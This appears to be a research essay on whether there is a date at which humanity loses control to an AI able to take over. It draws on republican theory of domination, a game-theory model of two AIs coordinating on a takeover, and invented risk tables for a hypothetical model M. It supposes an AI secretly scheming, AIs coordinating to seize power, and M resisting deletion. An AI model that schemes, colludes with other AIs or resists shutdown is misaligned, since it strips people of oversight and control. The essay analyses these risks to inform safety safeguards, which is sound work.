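Carlsmith makes two points that limit what we can conclude from this dependence. People won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, and the try may be objectively safe even if it is risky as far as anyone can tell. He imagines scientists who think there is a 10% chance that their experiment will set off a supervolcano. They might be unsure only because they don't know some fact about the volcano, and if that fact is favourable, the experiment is safe however badly they carry it out. Similarly, developers may not know whether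 an AI is secretly scheming against them, even though their training method doesn't produce schemers.

In that case, the AI would win if it tried, but there would be no real danger of it trying. Carlsmith's remarks don't show that the dependence is unreal. But the date isn't much use as a warning, because people can't recognise it when it arrives and it may bring no danger.

The claim that survival depends on the AI's choices does not hold for an AI whose training has made it unable to attempt a takeover, because it has no such choice to make. People's survival then depends on the training and on anyone who could undo it, such as a thief with a stolen copy.

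### The kind master

A long tradition in political philosophy, called republicanism after the ancient Roman republic, supports the idea that depending on someone else's choices means losing control. Republicans believe that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in their important choices.

The standard republican example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. Nobody interferes with the slave, but the master could withdraw his permission at any time. Republicans conclude that the slave is unfree, and they call the master's power over him domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives a more modern example, in which an employee can speak out about politics only because her employer, who could fire her for it, chooses not to.

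Pettit has long held that a master dominates the people under him even if his character is good. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) explains the view with the example of a doorkeeper who could shut any door at will. He dominates the people who want to walk through, however unlikely he is to stop them. Even if he sincerely believes that interference is wrong, he still dominates them, because he could act against that belief. On Pettit's view, people are free only if something outside the doorkeeper checks his power.

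An AI that could take over but chooses not to looks much like the kind master. Pettit also thinks someone can live under another's power and find out only afterwards. This fits the idea that humanity could lose control without noticing.

But Pettit's view might imply a later date than the argument does. He thinks someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere isn't able to interfere. So an AI that had overlooked an easy route to power wouldn't dominate anyone until it noticed the route. M knows in May that it could gamble on one of two routes, but it doesn't learn which one is open until September. It isn't clear whether, on Pettit's view, being able to gamble is enough for M to dominate anyone in May.

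Looking for a single moment when control is lost may be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that domination comes in degrees and that people can be dominated even if nobody has total power over them.

Republicans also have an answer about the AI that can't try. According to Simpson, Pettit allows that something inside an agent can remove its power over others, but only if it is disabling in the way a phobia is. An AI that training had left unable to attempt a takeover would therefore not dominate people, while one that considered the idea and always rejected it on principle would dominate them. Republicans judge domination by whose freedom depends on whose will, not by character, and people would still depend on the principled AI not changing its mind.

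### The group objection

Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in this sense. He imagines a slave with three masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could together. In one version, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, so the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. In another version, all three masters are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he would be wise to stay on good terms with them.

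Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, taking water from a village well. In the past, the villagers might have joined together to attack him for this. Now they have all sincerely rejected caste prejudice. But only their moral convictions protect him, and on Pettit's view convictions aren't enough.

Simpson proposes testing whether a group has power over someone by imagining that all its members decide to interfere together, while everyone else's intentions stay the same. If they would succeed, they have the power to interfere. By this test, some group has power over each of us, including kings, presidents and generals. The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a similar objection, and Pettit quotes him as concluding that republican assumptions "close off all avenues of escape".

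The objection is a serious problem for anyone who uses republicanism to date the loss of control. If people lose control whenever some group could overpower them by cooperating, they lost it long before computers existed. The first AI that could take over would only add to the many groups that could already overpower them.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group of people who could succeed together may still not be able to act together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Lovett and Pettit argue that even if two of them want to attack her and are willing to cooperate, they aren't able to do it together unless each knows what the other wants and they both know of a plan. Neither can easily find out what the other wants, because asking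 the wrong neighbour could expose them.

Lovett and Pettit contrast the jogger with a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and they know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help force him out. These customers do have power over him, even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

Game theory supports the reply. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, analyse a situation in which two agents can interfere with a third only if both contribute. We can apply their model to two AIs with some invented numbers. Suppose each AI values a takeover at 10, and joining an attempt costs 1. The table shows what each would gain:

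| | B joins | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A gains 9, B gains 9 | A loses 1, B gains 0 |
| A holds back | A gains 0, B loses 1 | Both gain 0 |

Each AI will join or hold back according to what it expects the other to do. If they expect each other to hold back, both will, even if they value a takeover at a million. Ingham and Lovett conclude that a group is able to interfere only if its members would act together when each cared enough. Two AIs that would always hold back therefore lack this ability, although they would win if they both joined.

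Pettit's latest version of the reply distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the possibility that a dangerous agent will come into existence. The kind master can already interfere, while the jogger's neighbours might form a gang one day but haven't yet.

Simpson doubts that such distinctions should matter to the victim, who has a reason to please the three masters either way. Lovett and Pettit accept that a slave may have good reason to fear a few masters who could easily start cooperating, but they attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will form a team, not to any power the masters already have. This is a reasonable way to save the definition of domination, but Lovett and Pettit thereby concede that people can have good reason to fear a group that doesn't yet dominate them. Anyone responsible for safety has to take that fear seriously.

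The group objection doesn't apply to a single AI that could take over without partners. For a group of AIs, the reply suggests that domination begins when they become able to coordinate. This could happen suddenly, because a change in what the AIs expect of one another can be enough, even if none of them becomes stronger. The jogger is safer than people facing copies of one model, because her neighbours don't think alike enough to infer one another's wishes from their own.

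### Depending on an AI and losing control to it

Suppose a landlord gains the power to evict a tenant whenever he likes. The tenant's home is now insecure, and she may have good reason to complain. But she still lives there, and she would lose her home on the day he evicted her, not the day he gained the power to do so.

"Losing control" can mean becoming insecure, like the tenant, or becoming unable to direct what happens. Suppose M never tries to take over and its developer deletes it at the end of September. During September, people still run their governments and companies, and M does what they tell it. They can still direct events, so in the second sense they depend on M's choices without having lost control. In the first sense they have lost control, but this only means that they were at M's mercy for a while, which is much less than a takeover.

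A republican could reply that the developer deleted M only because M let it happen. This is a fair point if M knew about the deletion and could have resisted it. It is also a good reason not to build a system in M's position. But people can't undo a takeover, and here their dependence on M ended in October.

An outside check might reduce M's power over people without anyone having to delete M. Ingham and Lovett consider two friends who share a house. One could hold the other captive, but would go to prison for it, so only a deranged person would do it. Ingham and Lovett think we can ignore such a possibility if nothing practical would change once everyone knew it wouldn't happen, knew that everyone else knew this, and so on (that is, once it was common knowledge). The friends already live as though neither would lock the other up, so nothing would change for them.

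We can't ignore the possibility that M will try to take over. If it became common knowledge that M would never try, the developer could save a lot of money on monitoring. But the same is true in January, when M's chance of success is 0.02, so the test doesn't show when M's power over people begins.

The law also works differently on the friends than it would on M. Courts can punish someone who locks up a housemate, but nobody could punish M after a successful takeover. The threat of punishment could therefore deter M only to the extent that its attempt might fail, and the chance of failure drops from 98% in January to 8% in September.

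Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, thinks that worries about domination combine a concern for protection from invasion with a separate objection to social hierarchy. He also thinks that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so an AI presumably couldn't be our superior in his sense. On his view, the remaining worry about M would be that it might actually harm people, so the likelihood of harm would matter a great deal.

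Pettit disagrees, because he thinks being under another agent's power is a reason for concern however unlikely the agent is to use it. But he accepts that the probability of interference is also a reason for concern, so a developer can act on that probability without deciding which of them is right about freedom.

### Calculating the risk without a date

If there is a 1% chance that M tries to take over in May, and a 36% chance that it succeeds if it tries, the risk of a takeover that month is 0.36%, or about 1 in 280. The calculation doesn't include a date on which people lost control, and adding one wouldn't change the answer.

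The same method works for longer periods. Suppose M can make only one attempt, and there is a 1% chance that it does so in each of these months:

| Month | Chance that M tries | Chance of success if it tries | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| March | 1% | 12% | 0.12% |
| May | 1% | 36% | 0.36% |
| July | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |
| September | 1% | 92% | 0.92% |
| All five months | 5% | | 2.02% |

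A date could mislead the developer. If we said people lose control once M has a 90% chance of success, the date would be in September. But 1.10 of the 2.02 percentage points of risk come from earlier months, so more than half of the risk would arise while people were supposedly still in control. With a 50% threshold, about a quarter of the risk would come before the date.

The calculation depends on when M is likely to try. If the whole 5% chance of an attempt fell in September, the risk would be 4.6%, compared with 0.1% if it all fell in January. An AI that understood its own chances would probably wait, so attempts should not be assumed to be spread evenly over the year.

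The dating argument is correct that an AI's motives matter more as it becomes more capable. Suppose better training halves the chance that M tries, from 1% to 0.5%. This lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points in January, 0.18 in May and 0.46 in September. The training reduces the risk 46 times as much in September as in January, but this benefit grows gradually rather than appearing on the day M "could" take over.

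### Where a date is still needed

People planning their work usually need a different date from the first moment an AI could succeed. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the important date is the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. For example, a career that requires ten years of training is a poor choice if it will be too late to help by then.

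The point of no return might come before or after an AI is first able to take over. It might come earlier if companies and governments had committed themselves so deeply to building dangerous systems that nobody could stop them. It might also come later. M could probably take over in September, but if its developer could still delete it then, people hadn't lost the ability to reduce the risk.

Planners don't need to know this date exactly either. Suppose a research project will take two years and be useless until it is finished, and there is a 40% chance that the point of no return comes first. The project then has 60% of the value it would have if it were certain to finish in time. If people's influence shrinks gradually, the project would lose some of its value even if it finished before the point of no return.

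Rules that require safeguards need a definite trigger. A company might promise to add a second monitoring team before any of its models has a 10% chance of taking over if it tried. Staff must know when the promise applies, and outsiders must be able to check whether the company kept it. Similarly, election officials need a voting age they can apply to everyone, even though nobody thinks people suddenly become better judges of politics on their eighteenth birthday.

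The trigger has to come early enough for people to act on it. Suppose hiring and training the second team takes three months, and the company finds in March that M has a 12% chance of success. By June, when the team is ready, M's chance will be about 48%, halfway between its chances in May and July. To have the team ready before M passed 10%, the company would have had to start hiring around the previous November, when M's chance was probably below 2%.

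The trigger should therefore be something the company can measure well before the danger arrives, such as a score on a set of difficult hacking tasks. It should also allow for measurement error. If the company's tests might show only a third of M's true chance of success, the second team should be ready by the time the tests show about 3%.
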